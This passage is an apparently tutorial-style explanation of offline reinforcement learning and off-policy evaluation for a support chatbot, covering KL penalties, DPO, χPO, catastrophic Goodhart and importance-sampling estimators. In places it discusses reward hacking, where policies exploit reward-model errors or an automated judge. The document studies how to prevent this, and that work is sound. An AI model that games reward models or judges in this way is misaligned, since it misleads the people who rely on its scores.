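A large weight can also reduce the policy's reward when the value estimates are accurate. If the network had correctly valued refunds at -1, the policy would earn 0.698 with a weight of 0.1 but only 0.674 with a weight of 1. To choose a good weight, the company would need to know how far to trust its estimates, and the penalty doesn't provide that information.

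### From one decision to a whole conversation

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to chatbots that write replies one word at a time from a vocabulary of 20,000. The state is the conversation so far, and each action is the next word. The reference policy, $p$, is a language model trained on existing conversations.

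Let $q(\tau)$ be the probability that the new policy produces a sequence of words $\tau$, and $p(\tau)$ the probability under the reference. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(\tau)]/c - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

Dividing the reward by $c$ has the same effect on the policy as multiplying the penalty by $c$. A sequence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the objective splits into one contribution per word:

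$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{c} + \log p(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The term $\log p$ favours words that the pretrained model finds likely, which keeps the language realistic. The average of $-\log \pi$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. Jaques and colleagues include the entropy term because dialogue models tend to repeat the same few replies.

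The penalty adds up over a conversation. If a policy makes each of 20 replies 1.25 times as likely as the reference policy does, the penalty is $\log 1.25 \approx 0.22$ per reply, or about 4.5 in total.

The same objective changes the Q-learning target. In Ψ-learning, the learner estimates a quantity that includes the reference's log probability:

$$\Psi(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) + \gamma \log \sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s',a')}.$$

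The policy then chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\Psi(s,a)}$. The logarithm of the sum is a soft maximum, which replaces the hard maximum in ordinary Q-learning. For asking a question in state A, the hard maximum gives a target of 1.2. The soft maximum gives 0.79 with a weight of 0.1 and 0.68 with a weight of 1, after multiplying by $c$ to return to the scale of user scores.

Jaques and colleagues argue that this reduces overestimation because the learner no longer takes a hard maximum over noisy estimates. It does reduce overestimation here, but the estimate of 0.79 is still above the 0.7 that the best logged behaviour earns, and the policy with that estimate actually earns -0.36. In live tests, people rated the KL-penalised chatbots higher than the unpenalised ones.

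### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence changes when the two policies swap places, as comparing two new policies in state B with the old chatbot's actual behaviour, $\beta$, shows:

| New policy | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always offers a fix | 0.105 | Infinite |
| Offers refunds 10% of the time, otherwise acts like the old chatbot | Infinite | 0.105 |

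The first direction, often called reverse KL, averages over the new policy's actions and penalises those the old chatbot rarely took. The second, forward KL, averages over the old chatbot's actions and penalises the new policy for dropping any of them. Reverse KL is the natural choice when the concern is untried actions. Forward KL is easier to compute from a log, because it amounts to rewarding the policy for imitating logged actions, but it penalises the policy very little for issuing a few refunds.

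*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves that a learner using forward KL can do well even when the log covers only the best penalised policy. The proof relies on both the penalty and pessimistic reward estimates.

### A penalty towards the behaviour policy

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) uses the behaviour policy as the reference and estimates it with a network trained to imitate the logged actions.

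The divergence penalty can be applied in two places. Policy regularisation applies it only when updating the policy. A value penalty also subtracts it from the Q-learning target, which lowers the value of actions that lead to later divergence. With a weight of 0.1 and the reference from state B, the value of asking would be 1.01 under policy regularisation and 0.79 under a value penalty.

Wu and colleagues tested both on four simulated robots, with five logs of a million steps for each. The value penalty usually did slightly better but was slightly more sensitive to its settings. They also compared KL with other measures of the difference between policies, and none was consistently best. A fixed penalty weight did modestly better than one adjusted during training. Their KL value penalty clearly outperformed BCQ, though they note that further tuning might have helped BCQ.

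These comparisons depended on trying six learning rates and five penalty strengths in the actual simulators. Wu and colleagues found that reusing settings tuned for another divergence measure would have made KL look worse than it was.

Kumar and colleagues had earlier argued that a policy should be free to choose any mix of logged actions, whatever their proportions in the log. A KL penalty pulls the policy towards those proportions. Even if escalations had averaged 0.9, a policy with a penalty weight of 1 and the old chatbot as reference would escalate only about 12% of the time. Wu and colleagues saw no clear benefit from dropping this pull on their robots. They expected that dropping it might matter more in problems with few states, or with a single decision, which is closer to the support chatbot's situation.

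### A penalty towards a pretrained model

A pretrained language model has learned from far more text than most companies have in their conversation logs. Jaques and colleagues argue that it therefore estimates which replies are plausible more reliably than a model trained on a small log. Because more than 40 chatbots produced their data, they also tried averaging several models into one reference policy.

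But a reply can be plausible without appearing in the log. Suppose a pretrained model, whose training data included many complaint emails, offers a fix 80% of the time in state B, a refund 10% of the time and an escalation 10% of the time. A policy trained with a weight of 1 and the wrong estimate would offer a refund 16% of the time and earn 0.41. The divergence would be small, even though the company has no data on refunds.

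*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) therefore keeps the two policies separate. Its guarantee depends on how well the behaviour policy covers the best policy under the penalty. With a pretrained reference, that best policy will offer some refunds, because under a KL penalty it gives positive probability to every action that the reference does. The log contains no refunds, so the coverage coefficient is infinite and the guarantee doesn't apply.

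### Direct preference optimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well on the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, uses the closed-form solution to skip the reward model. Taking logarithms of that solution and rearranging gives

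$$r(s,a) = c \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} + c \log Z(s).$$

The last term is hard to compute because $Z(s)$ sums over every possible reply. But it is the same for all replies to a given conversation, so it cancels when two replies are compared. Assume that people prefer reply $a$ to reply $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(s,a) - r(s,b))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. This is the Bradley-Terry model. DPO then trains the policy directly, maximising

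$$\sum \log \sigma\Big(c \log \frac{\pi(a_+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_+ \mid s)} - c \log \frac{\pi(a_- \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_- \mid s)}\Big)$$

over the logged comparisons, where $a_+$ is the preferred reply and $a_-$ is the other one.

This objective depends only on the replies that people compared. Suppose every comparison in state B was between a fix and an escalation. A policy that offers fixes 99.4% of the time, escalates 0.6% of the time and never offers refunds has the same ratio of fixes to escalations as the policy in the table that offers refunds 62% of the time. DPO gives both policies the same score, so which one training produces depends on how the network generalises.

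*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports that a model trained by DPO with a low KL weight failed to keep to the required output format on unfamiliar requests. The paper explains that DPO can improve on its training objective while the preferred reply becomes less likely, provided the rejected reply becomes less likely even faster. GRPO, an online method that scores newly generated replies, kept the correct format every time, even without a KL penalty. Very large KL weights held the model too close to its starting point to follow the format strictly.

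### The case for a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to protect a policy when the log covers only some of the possible replies. Their argument uses the average ratio between the two policies:

$$\bar C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}\Big].$$

$\bar C_\pi$ is the coverage coefficient with an average in place of the maximum. It is also the chi-squared divergence, up to a constant and a scale factor. Suppose the reference policy produced the data, and the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference's replies is $\epsilon$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average error on the new policy's replies is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{\bar C_\pi}$. A penalty on $\bar C_\pi$ therefore increases with how wrong the reward model could be on those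 replies.

This possible error can be large even when the KL divergence is small. If the reference gives a reply once in a million times and the new policy gives it 1% of the time, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, but $\bar C_\pi$ is about 101, so the average error could be ten times $\epsilon$.

The two penalties also allow very different increases in probability. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the penalty weight is 0.1, the KL penalty can let the policy make a reply up to about $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times as likely as the reference does, while the chi-squared penalty limits the increase to around 11 times. The variant of conservative Q-learning that subtracts $c(\pi/\beta - 1)$ from each action's value applies the same kind of penalty as chi-squared.

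Huang and colleagues turn this into a method called χPO by changing one line of DPO. They replace $\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio between the two policies, with $z + \log z$. The $z$ term comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the $\log z$ term comes from a KL penalty that they also keep. Without the KL penalty, the best policy could give some replies a probability of exactly zero, and the rearrangement behind DPO would no longer work. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also keeps the KL term in its own combined penalty, and *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO to private or corrupted preference labels.

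In state B, χPO's combined penalty with a weight of 0.1 would reduce refunds from 62% to 4.6% and raise the true average from -0.36 to 0.62. Most of this difference comes from the scale of the penalty, since a KL penalty with a weight of 0.33 would also reduce refunds to about 4.7% and raise the true average to 0.61.

### An example that no KL weight handles well

To separate the two penalties, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with four replies and $n$ logged comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe reply, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare replies each have probability $1/(2n)$. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. The fourth reply is common and worth 0.

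There is a reasonable chance that the log contains neither rare reply, in which case the learner may guess wrong about which one is good. It can't hope to find the better rare reply, but it should at least match the safe one. Applying their formulas to $n = 1{,}000$ gives:

| Penalty | Weight | Probability of safe reply | Probability of bad rare reply | Loss compared with always giving the safe reply |
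|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.48 |
| KL | 0.145 (about the best) | 94% | 3% | 0.03 |
| Combined chi-squared and KL | 0.05 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.003 |

If the KL weight is small, the bad reply can come to dominate the policy's output, but a larger weight keeps the policy producing the worthless common reply. As the log grows, the best achievable loss under KL shrinks far more slowly than under the combined penalty. In a more elaborate construction by Huang and colleagues, DPO fails at every weight.

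They also prove that χPO can compete with any policy the data cover well, with a loss that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\bar C_\pi/n}$. The proof has several conditions:

- The pairs of replies must come from the reference policy, and people's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The network must be able to represent the best policy under the penalty.
- The bound includes a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. This is about 7 for a range of 1 but nearly 3,000 for a range of 4, like the support chatbot's scores.
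- The best weight depends on quantities the company doesn't know. Huang and colleagues offer a default weight, but with it the loss grows in proportion to $\bar C_\pi$ instead of its square root.

If people's preferences can be circular, so that they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no method can offer a guarantee that requires the data to cover only one good policy.

In an experiment, they trained a language model with a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline.

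| Weight | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting, shown in the first row, the results are too close to tell which method is better. χPO does better when the penalty weight is too low or training runs too long. It also kept the model closer to the reference policy at the same nominal weight, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty overall. The results are good evidence that χPO tolerates poor tuning, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned DPO. This tolerance is useful to a company that can't test many settings on users.

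### How much data a KL penalty needs

Theoretical results since 2025 are more favourable to KL, though they use a different standard of success, namely how close a policy comes to the best policy under the penalty. To get within $\epsilon$ of that best policy, many earlier proofs required a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Newer proofs use the curvature that KL adds to the objective and require a number proportional to only $1/\epsilon$. For an accuracy of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 examples instead of 10,000.

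According to *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025), earlier proofs of the faster rate assumed that the log covered every candidate policy. The 2026 work on forward KL describes two ways to avoid this assumption for reverse KL. One adds pessimism. The other relies on the reference policy's coverage alone, but the data it needs can grow exponentially as the penalty weight shrinks. For single-step decisions, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes coverage of the best penalised policy as necessary and sufficient, assuming that the reference policy also produced the log.

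These results don't contradict Huang and colleagues, who measure loss in true reward. The faster rates apply to loss measured against the best policy under the penalty, which may itself be mediocre. With correct estimates and a weight of 1, that policy earns 0.674 in state B, while always offering a fix earns 0.7, so a learner could match the policy exactly and still fall 0.026 short.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

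Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail even when the divergence is almost zero. They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the reply's true value and $X$ is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in $t$.

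Suppose the learned reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the reference policy. Raising the total probability of replies that score above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds at least 10 to the average learned reward but only about 0.02 to the KL divergence. Raising the total probability of replies that score above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 to the average, but only about 0.0003 to the divergence.

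If the tail were exponential, $e^{-t}$, the same two changes would each require a KL divergence of about 10, because replies with such high rewards would be much rarer. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. If the true value $V$ is light-tailed, the true value of such policies approaches a level no higher than the reference's as the divergence approaches zero. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

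They also prove that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then lowering the KL weight towards zero raises the true value without limit.

To find out which case is realistic, they examined two open reward models. One scored 16,000 replies from a chat model, and the rewards looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed. Random text gave a less clear result for the same reward model. They also searched for inputs that would get extreme rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of over 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it can't rule out worse ones.

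Kwa and colleagues add that only some high-scoring policies are catastrophic, and that training may not find them. A bounded reward also prevents the unlimited version of the problem, so it can't arise for the support chatbot if the reward model keeps to the chatbot's scoring range of -2 to 2. But a single wrong estimate is enough to produce the 62% refund policy, even without a heavy tail.

Light-tailed errors aren't enough either unless they are independent of true value. Suppose a reward model errs only on mediocre replies. If its errors are spread widely enough, nearly all the highest scores will belong to mediocre replies, so selecting for very high scores brings the average true value back to mediocre. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence explains why heavy optimisation made models worse in earlier experiments, even though reward models appear light-tailed.

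In response, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$, which equals $\log \bar C_\pi$ at $\alpha = 2$. In the first example above, the reply group's ratio is a billion, so $\bar C_\pi$ is about a million even though KL is 0.02. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the learned reward can rise, provided the reward's tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$. This condition covers some heavy tails but not the power law in the example. Limiting the learned reward also doesn't guarantee better replies.

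### Improving the estimates instead

According to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), one of the field's most important open problems is still to determine the conditions under which optimising a learned reward stays safe. Two recent experiments suggest that the KL penalty partly substitutes for better reward estimates.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained policies against an ordinary reward model and against a pessimistic one, adjusted to give low estimates for unfamiliar replies. The KL penalty made the policy much better with the ordinary model, but the paper reports that it was unnecessary with the pessimistic one.

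*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards policies whose objective value barely changes when the network's parameters change slightly. The paper finds that reward models tend to be more accurate for such policies, and that gradient regularization outperformed a KL penalty across its language-model experiments. Models trained this way won more comparisons judged by GPT and were less prone to exploit an automated judge on maths problems. They generated new replies throughout training, so the result may not apply to DPO or other methods that learn only from logged replies.

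The support chatbot can combine its count-based low estimates with the KL penalty. For state B, those estimates were 0.66 for a fix, 0.29 for escalating and -2 for a refund. With the same reference policy and a KL weight of 0.1, the new policy offers a fix 99.7% of the time, almost never offers a refund, and earns 0.699.

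## Estimating a policy's value before it is deployed

Before the company releases a new policy, it needs to estimate the score that policy would earn. Averaging the scores of logged conversations that match the policy from start to finish works for "ask, then fix", but most new policies have few matches. For those, the company can reweight the logged conversations, fit a value function for the new policy, or do both.

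### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the log resemble one that the new policy might have produced. It multiplies each conversation's return by an importance weight, the probability of the logged actions under the target policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy:

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\beta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}, \qquad \hat J_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i.$$

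The company doesn't need to know how likely users are to react in a given way. Those probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of the ratio.

For "ask, then fix", each of the 720 matching conversations has a weight of $1/(0.8 \times 0.9) \approx 1.39$, and the other 280 have a weight of 0. The estimate is $720 \times 1.39 \times 0.7 / 1000 \approx 0.7$. For "ask, then escalate", 80 conversations have a weight of 12.5, and the estimate is 0.4.

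This estimator is unbiased, which means its average over all the logs the old chatbot could have produced equals the new policy's true value. That holds only if the old chatbot had some chance of taking every action the new policy takes, the company knows $\beta$, and no hidden confounder influenced the old chatbot's choices.

An unbiased estimate from a single log can still be far from the policy's true value. If the old chatbot had by chance escalated 70 times instead of 80, with the same average score, plain importance sampling would return $70 \times 12.5 \times 0.4 / 1000 = 0.35$. In a log of only ten conversations, one escalation with a score of 2 would produce an estimate of 2.5, higher than any score a user can give.

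Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of conversations:

$$\hat J_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

With 70 escalations, the weighted form still gives 0.4, and its estimate always stays within the range of the logged scores. It is biased in small logs, but the bias disappears as the log grows. For "ask, then fix", the standard error is about 0.023 for the plain form and 0.019 for the weighted form. For "ask, then escalate", it is 0.070 for the plain form and 0.056 for the weighted form.

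Estimating $\beta$ from the log can have a similar effect. If the company counted 70 escalations in 1,000 conversations, it would use a weight of $1/0.07 \approx 14.3$ instead of 12.5, and plain importance sampling would return 0.4 again. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that estimated probabilities can introduce bias but sometimes work better than the true ones.

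The per-decision form uses the fact that a reward can't depend on actions taken after it. It multiplies each reward by the weight of the actions up to that point only:

$$\hat J_{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t \gamma^t \rho_t^i\, r_t^i, \qquad \rho_t^i = \prod_{k \le t} \frac{\pi(a_k^i \mid s_k^i)}{\beta(a_k^i \mid s_k^i)}.$$

The per-decision and plain forms give the same estimate for the support chatbot because its users give only a single score, at the end of the conversation. If users also rated the chatbot's question, the per-decision form could use all 800 of those ratings to evaluate "ask, then escalate", each with a weight of 1.25. The plain form would use only the 80 from conversations that ended in an escalation.

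### Effective sample size

A few conversations with large weights can determine most of an importance sampling estimate. The effective sample size measures roughly how many equally weighted conversations would be as informative. The usual formula, which Kish published in 1965, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

When all the non-zero weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of matching conversations, which is 720 for "ask, then fix" and 80 for "ask, then escalate". A policy that always asks, then chooses between a fix and an escalation with equal probability, gives non-zero weight to all 800 conversations that reached state B. But its effective sample size is only 288, because each escalation has a weight of 6.25 and each fix has a weight of 0.69.

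The effective sample size can fall sharply as conversations get longer. Suppose the new policy always makes the same choice in a given situation, and the old chatbot made that choice with a fixed probability at every turn. The table gives the expected number of conversations, out of 1,000, in which the old chatbot made the new policy's choice at every turn.

| Agreement per turn | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
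|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 951 | 904 | 818 |
| 90% | 590 | 349 | 122 |
| 50% | 31 | 1 | 0.001 |

With 50% agreement over 20 turns, about one conversation in a million matches. Plain importance sampling is still unbiased, but that is no longer much use. If each log holds 1,000 conversations, about 999 out of every 1,000 logs contain no match and give an estimate of 0. The remaining log contains one match with a weight of about a million, so a score of 1 for that conversation, averaged over the log, gives an estimate of about 1,049.

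### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation does not need whole conversations to match. It learns the new policy's Q-values from single steps, starting with estimates of 0 and repeatedly fitting a new function to targets computed from the previous one:

$$\hat Q_k = \arg\min_Q \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \Big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \hat Q_{k-1}(s',a')\Big)^2.$$

This is Q-learning's target with the maximum replaced by an average over the new policy's actions. For "ask, then escalate", the first round assigns a value of 0.4 to escalating in state B. The second round carries that value back to asking in state A, so the estimate for the policy is 0.4. The method doesn't use $\beta$, so it works even when nobody recorded the old chatbot's probabilities.

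The main weakness of fitted Q evaluation is that it depends on the network's estimates for whatever actions the policy takes. It averages over those actions instead of taking a maximum, which would tend to select overestimates, but a policy trained by Q-learning already favors actions whose values were overestimated. If the new network also estimates 1.2 for a refund, fitted Q evaluation will value "ask, then refund" at 1.2.

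Repeated fitting can also be unstable without Bellman completeness, the usual assumption behind its guarantees. The Bellman update shrinks errors when they are averaged over the states the new policy visits, but the regression minimises errors over the states in the log. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) traces the instability to this mismatch.

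### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts with the value from fitted Q evaluation and uses importance weights to correct it. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to sequences in 2016. With $\hat V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a)$, the estimate is

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat V(s_0^i) + \sum_t \gamma^t \rho_t^i\big(r_t^i + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}^i) - \hat Q(s_t^i,a_t^i)\big)\Big].$$

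The term in round brackets is the amount by which a logged step turned out better or worse than the network predicted.

Suppose the network overestimates the value of a fix in state B as 0.9, and therefore also overestimates the value of asking in state A as 0.9. The first term of the estimate for "ask, then fix" is then 0.9. The step from A to B needs no correction because the two values are equal. In the 720 fixes, users' scores averaged 0.2 below the network's prediction. Each fix has a weight of 1.39, so the correction is -0.2 and the final estimate is 0.7.

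The estimator also works if the network's Q-values are correct but the weights are wrong. If the company thought the old chatbot offered a fix in state B only 80% of the time, the weight would be 1.56 and plain importance sampling would give 0.79. The doubly robust estimate would still be 0.7, because the errors it multiplies by the weights average to zero.

If the weight and the Q-value are both wrong, their errors multiply. A weight that is 12.5% too high and a Q-value that is 0.2 too high give an estimate of 0.675, which is off by $0.125 \times 0.2 = 0.025$. So the estimator is accurate when both are nearly right, but it can be less accurate than fitted Q evaluation when the weights are very large. Voloshin and colleagues explain that large weights amplify the randomness in what happens after each action, which no value function can predict. Thomas and Brunskill's weighted version, proposed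 in 2016, reduces this problem by normalising the weights at each step.

### Four estimates of a policy that offers refunds

The following table gives each estimator's result for the three policies that ask a question first, with standard errors in brackets. The results assume the network fits the log exactly and predicts 1.2 for a refund.

| Estimator | Ask, then fix | Ask, then escalate | Ask, then refund |
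|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.7 (0.023) | 0.4 (0.070) | 0 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.7 (0.019) | 0.4 (0.056) | Undefined |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.7 (0.019) | 0.4 (0.056) | 1.2 |
| Doubly robust | 0.7 (0.019) | 0.4 (0.056) | 1.2 |
| True value | 0.7 | 0.4 | -1 |

All four estimators work for the two policies that the log covers but fail for the refund policy, "ask, then refund". Every logged conversation has a weight of 0 under that policy, so plain importance sampling returns 0 and the weighted form divides 0 by 0. The doubly robust estimator can't correct the network's prediction without nonzero weights, so it returns that prediction unchanged.

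Weighted importance sampling fails in the most useful way for "ask, then refund" because it divides 0 by 0, and the undefined result can't be mistaken for an estimate. Plain importance sampling gives 0, which looks like a mediocre score, and its calculated standard error is also 0 because all 1,000 weighted returns are the same. The company can catch this failure by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 if the log covers the policy. The average is 1 for "ask, then fix" and 0 for "ask, then refund".

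Agreement between fitted Q evaluation and the doubly robust estimator might seem reassuring, but here they agree exactly and are both wrong by 2.2.

### Weighting states instead of whole conversations

Importance weights become extreme in long conversations because they multiply a ratio for every turn. Another group of methods weights each step by a single ratio, the one whose largest value is the coverage coefficient:

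$$\omega(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}, \qquad \hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t \omega(s_t^i,a_t^i)\, r_t^i.$$

This helps in Jiang and Xie's example of a single state with two actions chosen at random. In 1,000 episodes of 20 steps each, almost no episode matches a policy that always picks the first action, but about 10,000 of the 20,000 steps contain that action, each with a ratio of only 2.

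The log doesn't show $d^\pi$ directly, because the new policy has never run. The methods work it out from a balance equation. The new policy can be in a state either because the episode started there or because an earlier action led there, so

$$d^\pi(s',a') = \pi(a' \mid s')\Big[d_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,T(s' \mid s,a)\Big],$$

where $d_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$ and later visits count for less if $\gamma$ is below 1. For "ask, then fix", the equation gives one question and one fix per conversation, and so the same ratios as before, 1.25 and 1.39.

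In 2018, Liu and colleagues proposed a method of this kind that estimates the ratio for states and keeps an ordinary importance weight for the latest action only. Voloshin and colleagues found it highly competitive in long tasks with few states. It did less well when the states were images, because it relies on a measure of similarity between states that is hard to choose for images.

Many later methods train a second function, called a critic, to look for violations of the balance equation while the ratio is adjusted to remove them. Their guarantees depend on a critic flexible enough to find the violations. Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation, the method that van der Laan and Kallus propose, has no critic. Like fitted Q evaluation, it works in rounds:

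1. It starts with a guess for the ratio.
2. It puts that guess into the right-hand side of the balance equation, using the logged steps to represent where each action leads.
3. It fits a new ratio to the result, choosing the one with the smallest KL divergence.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the ratio settles.

They prove that, with unlimited data and a model that can represent the true ratio, each round multiplies the KL divergence from that ratio by at most $\gamma$. If $\gamma = 0.9$, at most about 0.5% of the initial divergence remains after 50 rounds. Unlike the usual guarantee for fitted Q evaluation, this one does not require Bellman completeness.

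The method still needs coverage, since the ratio for a refund is $1/0$, which is undefined. The main proof also assumes that the new policy has some chance of taking each action in the log. "Ask, then fix" violates this assumption because it never escalates. For logs with gaps, van der Laan and Kallus add a version that stops counting rewards as soon as the policy takes an action the log doesn't cover. If no reward is negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value.

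The company could use this version by adding 2 to every score and subtracting 2 from the resulting bound. For the chatbot that asks and then offers a refund 1% of the time, this again gives a lower bound of about 0.67 before sampling error, compared with a true value of 0.683. "Ask, then refund" would get a bound of -2, which is uninformative but not misleading.

### A comparison of 33 estimators

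Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, from small graphs to the Atari racing game Enduro. They varied task length, log size and the difference between the old and new policies. They repeated the experiment ten times for each condition and found the new policy's true value by running it 10,000 times. They then counted the conditions in which each estimator's error was within 10% of the lowest.

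| Estimator | Share of conditions in which it was near the best |
|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 23.7% |
| State-frequency ratios (Liu and colleagues) | 19.0% |
| Weighted doubly robust with fitted Q evaluation | 17.8% |
| Doubly robust with fitted Q evaluation | 12.9% |
| Learned model of the environment | 6.6% |
| Importance sampling | 6.3% |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 4.7% |
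| Weighted importance sampling | 2.5% |
| Average return in the log | 2.5% |

MAGIC, also from Thomas and Brunskill, uses the weighted doubly robust correction for the first part of an episode and fitted Q evaluation for the rest. It combines the estimates from several switching points to minimise the estimated error, but it was near the best in fewer than a third of the conditions tested.

How well each estimator did depended heavily on the task. In short tasks with few states and similar policies, fitted Q evaluation was near the best 41% of the time. When the researchers hid part of the state, it was never near the best, while MAGIC was near the best in 25% of conditions. A real chatbot's state always leaves something out, which is a reason to use weights as well as a value function. But poor estimates of $\beta$ made the weighted methods worse than simple value fitting. On Enduro, which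 has very long episodes, no value-fitting method gave a convincingly better estimate than the average return in the log.

Counting how often each estimator is near the best can make plain importance sampling look better than it is. Voloshin and colleagues recommend the weighted per-decision form and say that weighted methods tend to be more accurate, yet the plain form was near the best slightly more often. One possible reason is that plain importance sampling returns almost 0 when no logged trajectories match the policy being evaluated. Its relative squared error is then about 1, which can be among the lowest when every other estimator has a large error.

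The researchers also tested the common belief that long episodes are the main cause of bad estimates. The baseline had 50 episodes of 10 steps each, and the old policy chose a certain action 10% of the time while the new policy chose it 12.5% of the time. The researchers either extended the episodes to 100 steps or raised the new policy's rate to 90%. Either change raises the largest possible importance weight to about 3.5 billion.

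| Estimator | Baseline error | 100 steps | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.0006 | 0.017 | 1.0 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.0014 | 0.0010 | 2.0 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.0018 | 0.060 | 0.66 |
| State-frequency ratios | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.014 |

These are relative squared errors. For all four estimators, a large change in the policy increased the error much more than a tenfold increase in length did. A company with long conversations may therefore still get a useful estimate if its new chatbot's policy differs only slightly from the old one's.

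### Evaluating policies on simulated robots

Most of those environments were small. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder set of tests called DOPE, mostly with simulated robots. Each task has a log and between 10 and 96 policies. The researchers ran each policy for at least 1,000 episodes to find its true value. They measured how far each estimate was from the true value, how well the estimates ranked the policies, and how much worse the policy with the highest estimate was than the best policy.

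In the easier of the two groups of tasks, the logs record the whole training of online agents, and the policies being evaluated were trained on those same logs. In the harder group, the logs come from sources such as human demonstrations, random behaviour and single trained agents. The policies were trained separately online, so they are less likely to match the behaviour in the logs.

On the easier group, fitted Q evaluation and learned models of the environment clearly beat the weight-based methods, including two that estimate state-frequency ratios. On the harder group, one version of fitted Q evaluation had the lowest error, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator ranked the policies better. Fu and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.69 for the easier group and 0.25 for the harder one, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The harder group is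 closer to the situation of a company evaluating a chatbot built elsewhere.

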